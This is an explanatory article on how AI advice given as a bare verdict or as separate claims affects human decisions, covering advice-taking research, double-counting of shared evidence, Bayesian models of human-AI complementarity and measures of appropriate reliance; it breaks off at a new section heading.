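# AI advice that users can accept in part and check against their own evidence

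## What is the difference between a verdict and advice that can be taken in part?

AI systems advise people on diagnoses, prices, loans and the truth of news reports, and in many of these settings a person still makes the final decision. Verdict advice gives only a conclusion, such as "treat", "false" or "overpriced", perhaps with a confidence figure. Decomposed advice gives separate claims or component assessments, each of which the user can accept or reject. In partial acceptance, the user keeps some of an adviser's claims, rejects others, and decides using the remaining claims and their own evidence. Psychologists have studied advice-taking for decades, mostly with human advisers. Designers and computer scientists began studying it later, through work on AI systems whose outputs people can challenge.

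### One decision, three forms of advice

Suppose a physician must decide whether to treat a patient for a suspected disease. The physician and an AI adviser can both see a lab result in the patient's file. The AI also has a large store of past records, which the physician has never seen, showing that most patients with a similar history had the disease. The physician has seen at the bedside how ill the patient looks, but nobody has entered this in the file. The bedside observation is private evidence, meaning evidence that is relevant to the decision but that the AI lacks. The case simplifies an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), in which the physician contributes training, experience and impressions from the consultation, and the AI contributes patterns from historical records.

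The AI's advice could take any of these forms:

- "Treat."
- "The lab result is abnormal. Most past patients with a similar history had the disease. Treat."
- "The lab result is abnormal. Most past patients with a similar history had the disease."

A physician who receives the bare verdict can follow it or overrule it, but cannot tell whether it already takes the lab result into account. Amin and colleagues describe two errors that can result. The physician may add the test result to a recommendation that already includes it, or may trust the output too much when it leaves out something important about this patient. The paper *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* proposes that people leave to the model the information it has processed and concentrate on adjusting for what it lacked. In the paper's first experiment, people instead gave weight to the model's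 advice, the information behind it and the information only they had, and reweighing what the model had already used made their judgments worse. A physician told only "treat" could hardly follow the better strategy, because the word doesn't show what information the model processed.

When the claims come with the verdict, the physician can accept the lab finding, doubt the records (perhaps they come from a hospital with much older patients) and weigh the bedside observation against the remaining claims. If the AI gives evidence without a verdict, the physician has to do all the weighing. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind called Evaluative AI, which supplies evidence for or against a decision instead of a single recommendation. This is a disadvantage if the AI weighs evidence better than the physician does. Clinicians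 do seem to like seeing the separate findings. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which clinicians accepted AI-generated findings about an image more readily than the AI's synthesis of them. But this is only evidence of preference, and people can prefer a format that doesn't make them more accurate.

### Moving towards a number and accepting a claim

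The standard laboratory setup for studying advice is the judge-adviser system. As Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, describe it, one person, the judge, makes an initial estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The usual measure of the advice's influence, which they credit to Harvey and Fischer's work from 1997, is the weight of advice:

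weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A judge who dates a historical event to 1850, receives the advice "1890" and settles on 1862 has moved 12 of the 40 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it has a weight of 1. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and report that in estimation tasks people move about a third of the way to the adviser's number. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants, gives 32%, 37% or 48%, depending on whether the description of the adviser suggested low, neutral or high quality.

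An average weight of a third may not describe the typical judge, because it also arises if one judge in three adopts the advice and the other two ignore it. Judges often do choose one number over the other instead of averaging. Advice can also have an effect when its weight is zero. In six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to the judge's own estimate often left the estimate unchanged but made the judge more confident in it. If the physician's AI agrees with the physician only because both have read the same lab result, that extra confidence is partly unjustified.

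The weight-of-advice formula does not distinguish between accepting part of the advice and moving part of the way towards it. Suppose two physicians each start with a low probability of disease, see a higher figure from the AI and finish halfway between the two. The first half-trusts the AI, while the second accepts its claim about the lab result and rejects its claim about the records. Both have a weight of advice of 0.5. If the laboratory then reports that it mixed up two samples, the second physician knows what to take back, but the first does not know how much of the estimate to revise. A yes-or-no verdict does not allow even partial movement to be recorded unless the physician reports a probability.

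The psychological literature on advice is therefore less help here than its size suggests. Advice in psychology experiments can be a recommendation, an estimate, extra information or guidance on how to decide, but Kämmer and colleagues note that laboratory researchers still study numerical estimates more than any other type.

### When one claim falls

What a user should do after rejecting a claim depends on how the claim connects to the others. Vasileiou and colleagues give a medical example. An AI concludes "prescribe medication X" from two premises: the patient's symptoms match condition Y, and X treats Y effectively. Neither premise supports the prescription without the other. A physician who knows that the patient has a contraindication adds it as an attack on the second premise, and the conclusion may flip to "avoid X". The first premise is as true as before, but it no longer gives any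 reason to prescribe X. (Strictly, a contraindication does not show that X fails against Y. It shows that the argument also needed an unstated premise, that nothing about this patient rules the drug out. Lists of claims can easily omit a premise of that sort.)

Other reasons support a conclusion independently. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a film recommender in which the acting, the themes and the writing each support the overall rating on their own. A viewer who dislikes the acting can discount it and keep the rest. Under one rule the paper describes for combining separate reasons, each reason has a strength between 0 and 1, and the combined support is 1 minus the product of the amounts by which the strengths fall short of 1. Reasons of strength 0.6 and 0.5 then give a combined support of 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The conclusion's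 score rises by that fraction of the gap between its starting score and 1, so a conclusion that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.9. Without the weaker reason, it still reaches 0.8. If the two were premises that worked only together, removing either would return the conclusion to 0.5.

Argumentation theorists call premises linked if they need each other and convergent if each is a reason on its own. The physician's two claims could be either, depending on how the second is worded. "Most past patients with a similar history had the disease" supports the diagnosis independently of the lab result. "Most past patients with this lab result had the disease" depends on the lab result, so if the samples were mixed up, it no longer applies to this patient, even though nobody has found a fault in the records. The two versions look alike in a bulleted list, so a physician might cross out the lab result but still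 count the linked claim as evidence. A physician who treats convergent reasons as linked would instead discard good evidence along with the bad.

### Reliance, complementarity and contestability

Overreliance means following AI advice when one's own judgment would have served better, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice when following it would have served better. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's unaided judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision were right. They count overreliance as harmful when the person was right but the AI and the final decision were wrong. They call the harm from rejecting good advice "detrimental self-reliance", which occurs when the AI was right but the person and the final decision were wrong. Frequent agreement with the AI therefore does not prove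 overreliance, since the AI may often be right.

Complementarity, or synergy, means that the human and the AI together decide better than either does alone. For Campagner and colleagues, the final decision must be more likely to be correct than the person's own decision and than the AI's. This is hard to achieve. For example, a person and an AI might judge 100 yes-or-no cases, with both right in 60 and both wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, where the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times, so the AI alone scores 80 and the person alone 70. If the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, the pair beats the AI only by getting more than 20 of the 30 disagreements right. To do that, the person has to overrule the AI in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula may predict well that a man will go to the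 cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The bedside observation could give the physician a similar reason to overrule the AI.

Advice is contestable when a user can challenge its parts and the conclusion changes as the challenge warrants. Listing the claims is not enough. If the physician rejects the lab result and the AI's recommendation stays at "treat" regardless, the list has given the physician no way to change the recommendation. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore require decisions to be open to inspection and revision.

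The idea of contestable advice has roots in design research and law. Yin and colleagues cite earlier design proposals, including 2017 work by Tad Hirsch and colleagues on software for assessing psychotherapists. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. This right belongs to the person the decision affects, such as a patient or a loan applicant, who usually exercises it after the decision is made. Contestable advice gives a similar power to the person who is still deciding.

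The words "as the challenge warrants" matter because one technical version of contestability leaves out that condition. Yin and colleagues ask how to adjust the weights on the links between arguments so that a chosen conclusion reaches a desired strength. This is sensible for a film recommender, since the weights represent the viewer's tastes. A physician who used the same procedure on a diagnosis would be fitting the reasons to a conclusion already chosen.

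### Why the form of advice came into question

The form of AI advice matters much more because people, on average, do not combine the advice well with what they already know. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, so the shortfall against the better of the two is small.

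Results varied widely around the average. The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. The combination showed a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, and a loss of 0.27 on decisions. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

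The gap has persisted in research on newer systems, despite an earlier sign that it might be closing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the same meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022–23 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, using AI agents to find and screen the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell short of the better party by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier meta-analysis's, so the result does not establish that the problem has grown. The evidence is thinner in clinical medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026),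 in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Two of them together showed a gain of about five percentage points over clinicians alone on diagnostic and management scores, but where studies also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with AI did not always beat it.

Neither of the two large meta-analyses compares verdict advice with decomposed advice. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final one. Adding an explanation or a confidence figure made no significant difference in that analysis. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but a user can make such gains just by agreeing more often with an AI that is better at the task. Giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks was also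 associated with better results in the 2026 data, even compared with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that link as a hypothesis for controlled experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Dividing the work also differs from dividing the advice, because a physician who receives a list of claims still has to judge every one.

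## Why might a verdict waste what the user knows?

A user who sees an AI's answer can copy it or ignore it, so a perfectly rational user would decide, on average, at least as well as the AI alone and at least as well as they would without its help. People fall short of this standard, perhaps partly because a verdict does not separate the evidence they already have from the evidence they lack.

### The physician's case in odds

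Suppose half of all patients like this one have the disease, so the physician starts with odds of 1:1. Each item of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor equal to its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. The abnormal lab result, which the physician and the AI have both seen, has a factor of 4. The pattern in the AI's records has a factor of 3. The patient looks well at the bedside, which has a factor of 1/6. Assume also that the three items are independent given the disease, meaning that knowing one item doesn't help predict the others among patients who have the disease or among patients who don't. The physician can then multiply the factors.

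| Who combines what | Calculation | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4 × 1/6 | 2:3 | 40% |
| AI alone | 4 × 3 | 12:1 | 92% |
| Physician treats the AI's figure as independent | (4 × 3) × (4 × 1/6) | 8:1 | 89% |
| Physician counts every item once | 4 × 3 × 1/6 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Physician counts every item once but drops the record pattern | 4 × 1/6 | 2:3 | 40% |

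The AI's 92% is correct given the evidence the AI has. The physician mistakenly treats it like the opinion of a colleague who has seen entirely different evidence. This counts the lab result twice and gives 89% instead of 67%. If treatment is worth its risks only above 75%, the physician treats a patient who should not be treated.

A physician who is told 92% could undo the mistake by dividing the AI's odds of 12:1 by 4, but only if they know that the AI used the lab result and how much weight the AI gave it. The recommendation "treat" helps even less. If the AI recommends treatment whenever its own probability is above 75%, "treat" could mean any odds above 3:1.

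With claim-by-claim advice, the correction is easy in principle. The physician recognises the lab result, counts it once, adds the record pattern and arrives at 67%. If the records don't apply to this patient, the physician can reject the pattern and return to 40%. But a claim such as "most past patients with a similar history had the disease" doesn't specify the factor of 3, so the physician has to guess its strength unless the AI supplies it. The physician may also wrongly reject a sound pattern and return to 40% when the estimate should be 67%.

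Starting from even odds hides the risk of counting the base rate twice. If only one patient in ten had the disease, the physician's percentage and the AI's would both include that base rate, and multiplying their odds would count it twice. The result would be 9%, when the right answer is 18%. Double-counting exaggerates whatever the user and the AI share, so it doesn't always push the user towards the AI's conclusion.

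### What an AI adds to what the user knows

Amin and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general model. Let H stand for the user's information and A for the AI's output. The value of any signal S is the amount by which it could reduce the expected loss from a decision if the user made the best possible use of it:

v(S) = expected loss with no information − expected loss with the best use of S

For a user who already has H, the relevant quantity is the marginal value of the AI's information:

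v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

The value an AI adds to what the user already knows can be far smaller than v(A), the AI's value on its own. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very useful to a novice and add almost nothing for the expert. The added value can also be far larger than v(A). In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the physician and the AI, working from different evidence, each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which is too low to justify treatment, so neither the physician's flag nor the AI's is worth much alone. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%. A benchmark score measures something close to v(A), and a new model can raise that score just by getting better at what its users already know.

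The actual effect of the advice also depends on what the user does with it. For squared error and a family of similar measures, Amin and colleagues prove that

improvement from AI help = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The penalty is the average distance, on the same measure, between the user's decision and the best decision possible from H and A together. When the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the user does worse with the AI than without it.

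Whether the AI's figure helps or harms can depend on the measure. The physician who double-counts ends 22 percentage points above the correct 67%, while the unaided physician was 27 points below it, so the figure slightly reduces squared error. But if the rule is to treat above 75%, the figure does harm, because it leads the physician to treat when the physician alone would rightly have held back.

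### When an informative AI makes decisions worse

To find out when the penalty dominates, Amin and colleagues imagine a large number of small, equally informative cues, of which the user and the AI have each seen some. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the user has also seen. It ranges from 0, when everything the AI contributes is new to the user, to 1, when none of it is. If the AI improves by drawing more cues from the same pool, the user has seen about the same share of the new cues as of the old ones, so λ stays roughly constant across model generations. A new kind of input, such as a bedside sensor, could change λ.

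The model's user then commits correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of information as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. This user knows exactly how reliable each source is and makes no other mistake. Write τ₀, τ_H and τ_A for the precision (one divided by the variance) of the user's starting knowledge, the user's evidence and the AI's evidence. The expected squared error of the user's final estimate is

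1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the user would make if the two sources really were independent. The second is the cost of overlap, and it vanishes when λ is zero. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to 0.7 gives these expected errors, where lower is better:

| Precision of the AI | User alone | AI alone | User who double-counts | User who pools correctly |
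|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.437 |

The weakest AI in the table is informative, since a user who pooled correctly would cut the error from 0.500 to 0.486. But the user who double-counts does worse than with no AI. Most of this AI's cues are ones the user already has, so its agreement leads the user to give too much weight to those cues and their random error. The few new cues don't make up for that. An AI of precision 1.0 adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double-counting, and the user and AI together are more accurate than either alone. At 1.25, the AI alone is more accurate than the pair, because the user's way of combining the evidence loses more accuracy than the user's private evidence adds.

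Those three stages make up the intermediate regime, which in general begins at an overlap of one half. Below one half, the AI brings more new cues than old ones, and even a weak AI helps a user who double-counts. The pair then does best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. The intermediate regime ends at

½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

which is 0.75 in the example and moves closer to 1 as the user's evidence grows stronger relative to the starting knowledge. Above that limit, the user with AI help is never the best option. The user should decide alone while the AI is the weaker of the two, and the AI should decide alone once it is the stronger.

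Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, handing it the decision eventually becomes the best choice unless people learn to use it better. That holds only if the AI can keep gathering cues. If the user's evidence outweighs everything the AI can access, the user stays more accurate than the AI no matter how much of that evidence the AI reads. In the model, a user who combines the two sources of evidence correctly always adds something, so the only reason to replace the user is that people double-count the evidence they share with the AI. Better interfaces or training could therefore keep the user worth consulting for longer. Amin and colleagues suggest separating the new part of the AI's information from the redundant part, and training AI systems to predict what people miss. The second proposal could work without a list of claims, but the developer would need to know what the user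 already knows.

### Do people count shared evidence twice?

The model assumes correlation neglect, and people do commit it in the laboratory. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a hidden number, such as how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each drew an independent signal. Participants saw the first computer's signal directly and reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged that signal with one other computer's. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives the first signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

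In one task, using the signals correctly gave an answer of 71.25 and plain averaging gave 96.63. The median participant answered 88, compared with 71.2 in a comparison group whose intermediaries each passed on one signal unmixed. On a scale from 0 (correct use) to 1 (ignoring the overlap completely), the median participant scored 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the comparison group. Tripling the stakes made no difference, and participants did not improve over the ten tasks. When Enke and Zimmermann sorted participants into two types, about 17% used the signals almost correctly and the other 83% ignored most of the overlap.

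People could handle the overlap once they thought about it, but most did not think about it unprompted, even though a diagram on the screen showed where each number came from. The arithmetic was not too hard, since the median score was 0 in a simpler version of the task, and a short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did lowered it to 0.09 in the original version. Participants also did not simply take every number at face value, since they corrected almost perfectly when the intermediaries multiplied each signal by 1.5 instead of mixing signals.

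Experts do something similar with a real AI system. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and an ideal combination of its assessment and one radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

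Seeing the AI's figures moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their assessments 4% closer to the expert standard, so they did hold useful private evidence. The AI's figures improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. A rational user would not, on average, do worse in either case.

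To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. In the best-fitting one, radiologists made two errors. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image and the instructions had told them that the AI used only the X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight: 0.26 on its evidence and 0.88 on their own prior opinion, where correct updating would give each a weight of 1. (The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds.)

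Double-counting and underweighting can offset each other. A physician with the radiologists' weights who heard the AI's 92% would finish at about 57%, closer to the correct 67% than the 89% that double-counting alone produces. If a list of claims removed the double-counting but not the underweighting, the same physician would give the record pattern a weight of 0.26 and finish at about 48%, further from the correct answer. The radiologists' weights may not apply to other tasks, but the calculation shows that a design that removes one error can make decisions worse if another error was offsetting it.

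Neglecting overlap can even move the user's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the lab result still has a factor of 4, but the record pattern has a factor of 1/2 and the physician has no bedside evidence. The physician starts at 80% and the AI's figure is 67%. The AI has seen everything the physician has, plus the record pattern, which counts against disease, so the physician should come down to 67%. A physician who treats the 67% as fresh evidence for disease goes up to 89%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, neglecting the overlap would push a radiologist the opposite way from correct updating. In those assessments, the AI's help increased the average distance from the expert standard by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while correct use would have reduced it by 0.085.

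Given how the radiologists behaved, the best arrangement Agarwal and colleagues found sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's probabilities. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI help. The AI was an image classifier that gave a probability for each condition without reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to generative AI.

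In an experiment from July 2026, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the hidden workings behind the AI's recommendations. Participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw only a verdict from the AI ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. Counting any probability above 50% as a call of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time.

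When people already put the probability that someone was over 21 above about 62%, an "Over 21" recommendation from the AI left their average answer where it was. The AI gave that recommendation for 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of the people under 21, so someone at 70% who treated it as independent evidence would have moved to about 87%. People moved much more when the AI disagreed with them. Those who had given a probability of 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, although the same calculation would take someone at 2.5% only to about 7%. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their answers.

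These results don't fit the idea that people simply add the AI's evidence to their own. Kovach and colleagues found that the kind of formula Agarwal and colleagues use, which assumes people ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, predicted average responses worse than two rules that allow people to react strongly when the AI contradicts them. But the experiment didn't test for double-counting. The participant and the AI saw the same photograph, so a participant who didn't change their answer when the AI agreed may have recognised the agreement as redundant, or may just have seen no reason to move the slider. The evidence for double-counting is strong in the laboratory task with numbers, and good but indirect for the radiologists, because it depends on which model fits best. It isn't yet known whether people double-count one-line recommendations.

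### Can an exchange of numbers pool the evidence instead?

The physician might not need to see the claims. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a doctor and a predictive model that have different evidence. For example, the doctor may know how a patient reacts to touch, while the model draws on a large dataset. They exchange probabilities without giving reasons. The model gives its estimate, the doctor replies with another, the model revises its own, and they continue until the two estimates are close.

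With two ideal reasoners, this works in the physician's case. The AI outputs 92%, or odds of 12:1. The physician knows that the lab result accounts for a factor of 4, infers that the AI has other evidence worth a factor of 3, and replies with 67%, or odds of 2:1. The AI infers from the drop in odds that the physician has private evidence worth a factor of 1/6, and moves to 67% as well. After two messages, both estimates reflect all three pieces of evidence, and the physician never had to describe the bedside observation.

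Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 concerns rational people who share starting beliefs, and Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 how quickly such people converge. Collina and colleagues replace full rationality with a weaker condition, conversation calibration. The doctor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of patients turn out to have the disease among all those for whom the AI's last figure was 90% and the doctor replied with 70%. The same must hold for every other pair of figures in every round, and the AI must meet the matching condition. If both are calibrated, then over enough cases their figures come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, in all but a fraction δ of the cases. Their final figures are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

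When a calibrated reply differs from the previous figure by more than ε, it must lower the squared error by at least ε² on average. Each round in which more than a fraction δ of the conversations are still going lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least δε². Squared error on a probability starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. Each extra round of disagreement in a long conversation therefore makes the final figure more accurate on average.

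"Quickly" here means within a guaranteed maximum number of rounds, which is 1,000 for agreement within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases. That is the worst case, and the physician's example needed only two messages. In another version of the protocol, the parties exchange only the action each thinks best, such as a treatment or a test, so the doctor doesn't have to give numbers. In this version, ε measures how much worse each party thinks the other's proposed action is, and the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1.

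This is the best argument against exposing claims. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that meets its half of the condition, whoever it is talking to. The physician's half is much harder to meet. It doesn't require full rationality, but it does require replies that are right on average for each combination of figures, which rules out systematic double-counting. The participants who judged ages did not meet this requirement. If their final probabilities had been calibrated in this way, given the AI's recommendation, their calls would have been right at least as often as the AI's, but they were right about 10 percentage points less often. Those participants went straight from one photograph to the next, whereas the protocol shows both parties the true outcome after every case, so a doctor would have some chance to learn. But the protocol needs those outcomes,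 and nobody can obtain them for most of the conditions in the radiology experiment.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the parties have shared everything they know. Suppose patients have a bad reaction exactly when they carry a certain gene variant or take a certain supplement, but not both. Half of all patients carry the variant and, independently, half take the supplement. The AI can see the gene test, and only the physician knows about the supplement. Each puts the risk at 50% from its own evidence, so they agree at once and the conversation ends without either learning anything. If they had exchanged the two facts, they would have known for certain whether the patient would react. Amin and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that an AI's marginal value can be any number of times larger than its value alone. Collina and colleagues guarantee a result more accurate than the parties'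 first estimates when the parties don't agree at once, but not one as accurate as the combined evidence allows.

### Would users notice the overlap in a list?

With a list of claims, the physician instead has to recognise that "the lab result is abnormal" refers to a result they have already taken into account. The experiments give reasons to doubt that this is as easy as it looks in this example. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had a diagram of the overlap in front of them and mostly ignored it until a hint drew their attention to it. The radiologists knew that the AI had read only the X-ray they were reading. A list of claims could draw attention to the overlap as the hint did, because it names the shared item at the moment of decision, or it could be mostly ignored like the diagram.

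According to Enke and Zimmermann, people are less likely to notice double-counting as the number of signals and messages grows, so users could miss an overlap in a list of ten claims that they would notice in a list of two. Users also can't detect some overlaps from the wording of the claims. If the "similar history" in the AI's records includes earlier doctors' notes on how ill their patients looked, the pattern in the records is not independent of the physician's own bedside observation, and the physician couldn't tell this from the list.

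We can't tell from theory which of these effects is larger. Experiments on decomposed advice could show this if they gave users one piece of evidence that the AI also had, and recorded probabilities as well as choices. In the physician's case, users who notice the overlap and weigh the evidence correctly should finish near 67%, and users who miss it should finish near 89%. The radiologists' other error, giving the AI too little weight, makes the results harder to interpret, because a user who makes it and also double-counts could finish at 67% by accident.

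## How can good use of advice be told from mere agreement?

Correct final decisions are weak evidence that people used advice well. A physician who makes two errors can still reach the right probability, and someone who copies every verdict from a good AI will usually be right. Several measures separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. Most treat the advice as a single verdict, so they need some adapting for advice that people can accept in part.

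### Why accuracy can rise without better judgment

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. People use it through one of three interfaces:

- With interface A, they follow 70% of the right verdicts and overrule 50% of the wrong ones.
- With interface B, they follow 90% of the right verdicts and overrule 20% of the wrong ones.
- With interface C, they follow 80% of the right verdicts and overrule 60% of the wrong ones.

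*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts such decisions into four outcomes by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it. The table shows how many cases had each outcome, using Mishra and colleagues' names for the outcomes.

| Interface | Correct adherence (follows right advice) | Detrimental overriding (overrules right advice) | Detrimental adherence (follows wrong advice) | Corrective overriding (overrules wrong advice) | Correct decisions |
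|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 66 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 76 |

B and C both produce ten more correct decisions than A, but people using B catch fewer of the AI's errors than people using A, so B does better overall only because the AI is usually right. If the AI were right in only 50 cases and people kept the same habits, A would score 60, B 55 and C 70. B beats A only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, while C beats A whatever the AI's accuracy.

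Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the score to expect from people who can't tell right advice from wrong. If such people follow a share f of the verdicts from an AI with accuracy p, then

expected accuracy = f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)

People using A follow 66 of the 100 verdicts. Following 66 at random would give 59.6 correct decisions on average, so their choice of which verdicts to follow adds 6.4. The same calculation gives 3.2 for B and 12.8 for C. B and C each lead to ten more correct decisions than A. With B, greater agreement adds 13.2, but poorer choices about which verdicts to follow remove 3.2. With C, better choices add 6.4 and somewhat greater agreement adds 3.6.

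Signal detection theory makes a similar separation. It distinguishes sensitivity, written d′, from the criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. For advice, d′ can be calculated as

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. This gives 0.52 for A, 0.44 for B and 1.09 for C. People using B are slightly less sensitive to the AI's errors than people using A, and much readier to say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to AI-assisted decisions and reports that recommendations lowered people's evidence threshold although accuracy stayed similar across designs.

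None of the three interfaces matches the AI's own score of 80. Even a score that beats the AI's may be luck if there are few cases. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, a person who follows seven of its ten verdicts, chosen at random, has an 18% chance of outscoring it.

### What would the person have decided alone?

Correct adherence includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. To exclude them, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the judge-adviser setup, with one answer before the advice and another after it. They then calculate two ratios, using only cases where the first answer differed from the AI's:

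relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

In the earlier example, the person and the AI disagree in 30 of 100 cases, with the AI right in 20 of them and the person in 10. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of those 20 cases and keeps their own answer in 6 of those 10, RAIR is 0.75 and RSR is 0.6. Both were right from the start in another 60 cases, so the person ends with 81 correct decisions, one more than the AI.

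Neither ratio means much without the other. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two ratios add up to about 100% at any rate of random switching, so only a sum clearly above 100% is a sign that someone can tell right advice from wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with fake hotel reviews, people who saw only the AI's verdicts had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. They switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. The paper nevertheless takes the RSR as evidence that they could recognise wrong advice.

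Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because one can't tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. RAIR and RSR therefore don't measure any harm that advice does by agreeing with people. For example, if a physician becomes too confident because an AI that read the same lab result agrees with her, neither ratio changes.

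Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings they see the case and the advice together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate acceptance without a first answer, by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. If 40% of the control group and 25% of the advised group disagree with the AI on a case, the estimated acceptance rate is 15/40, or 37.5%. If the advised group disagrees with the AI more often than the control group, the method sets the rate to zero. Chance differences between the groups can therefore look like acceptance, because the method counts only those in the AI's favour.

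### Was the choice reasonable at the time?

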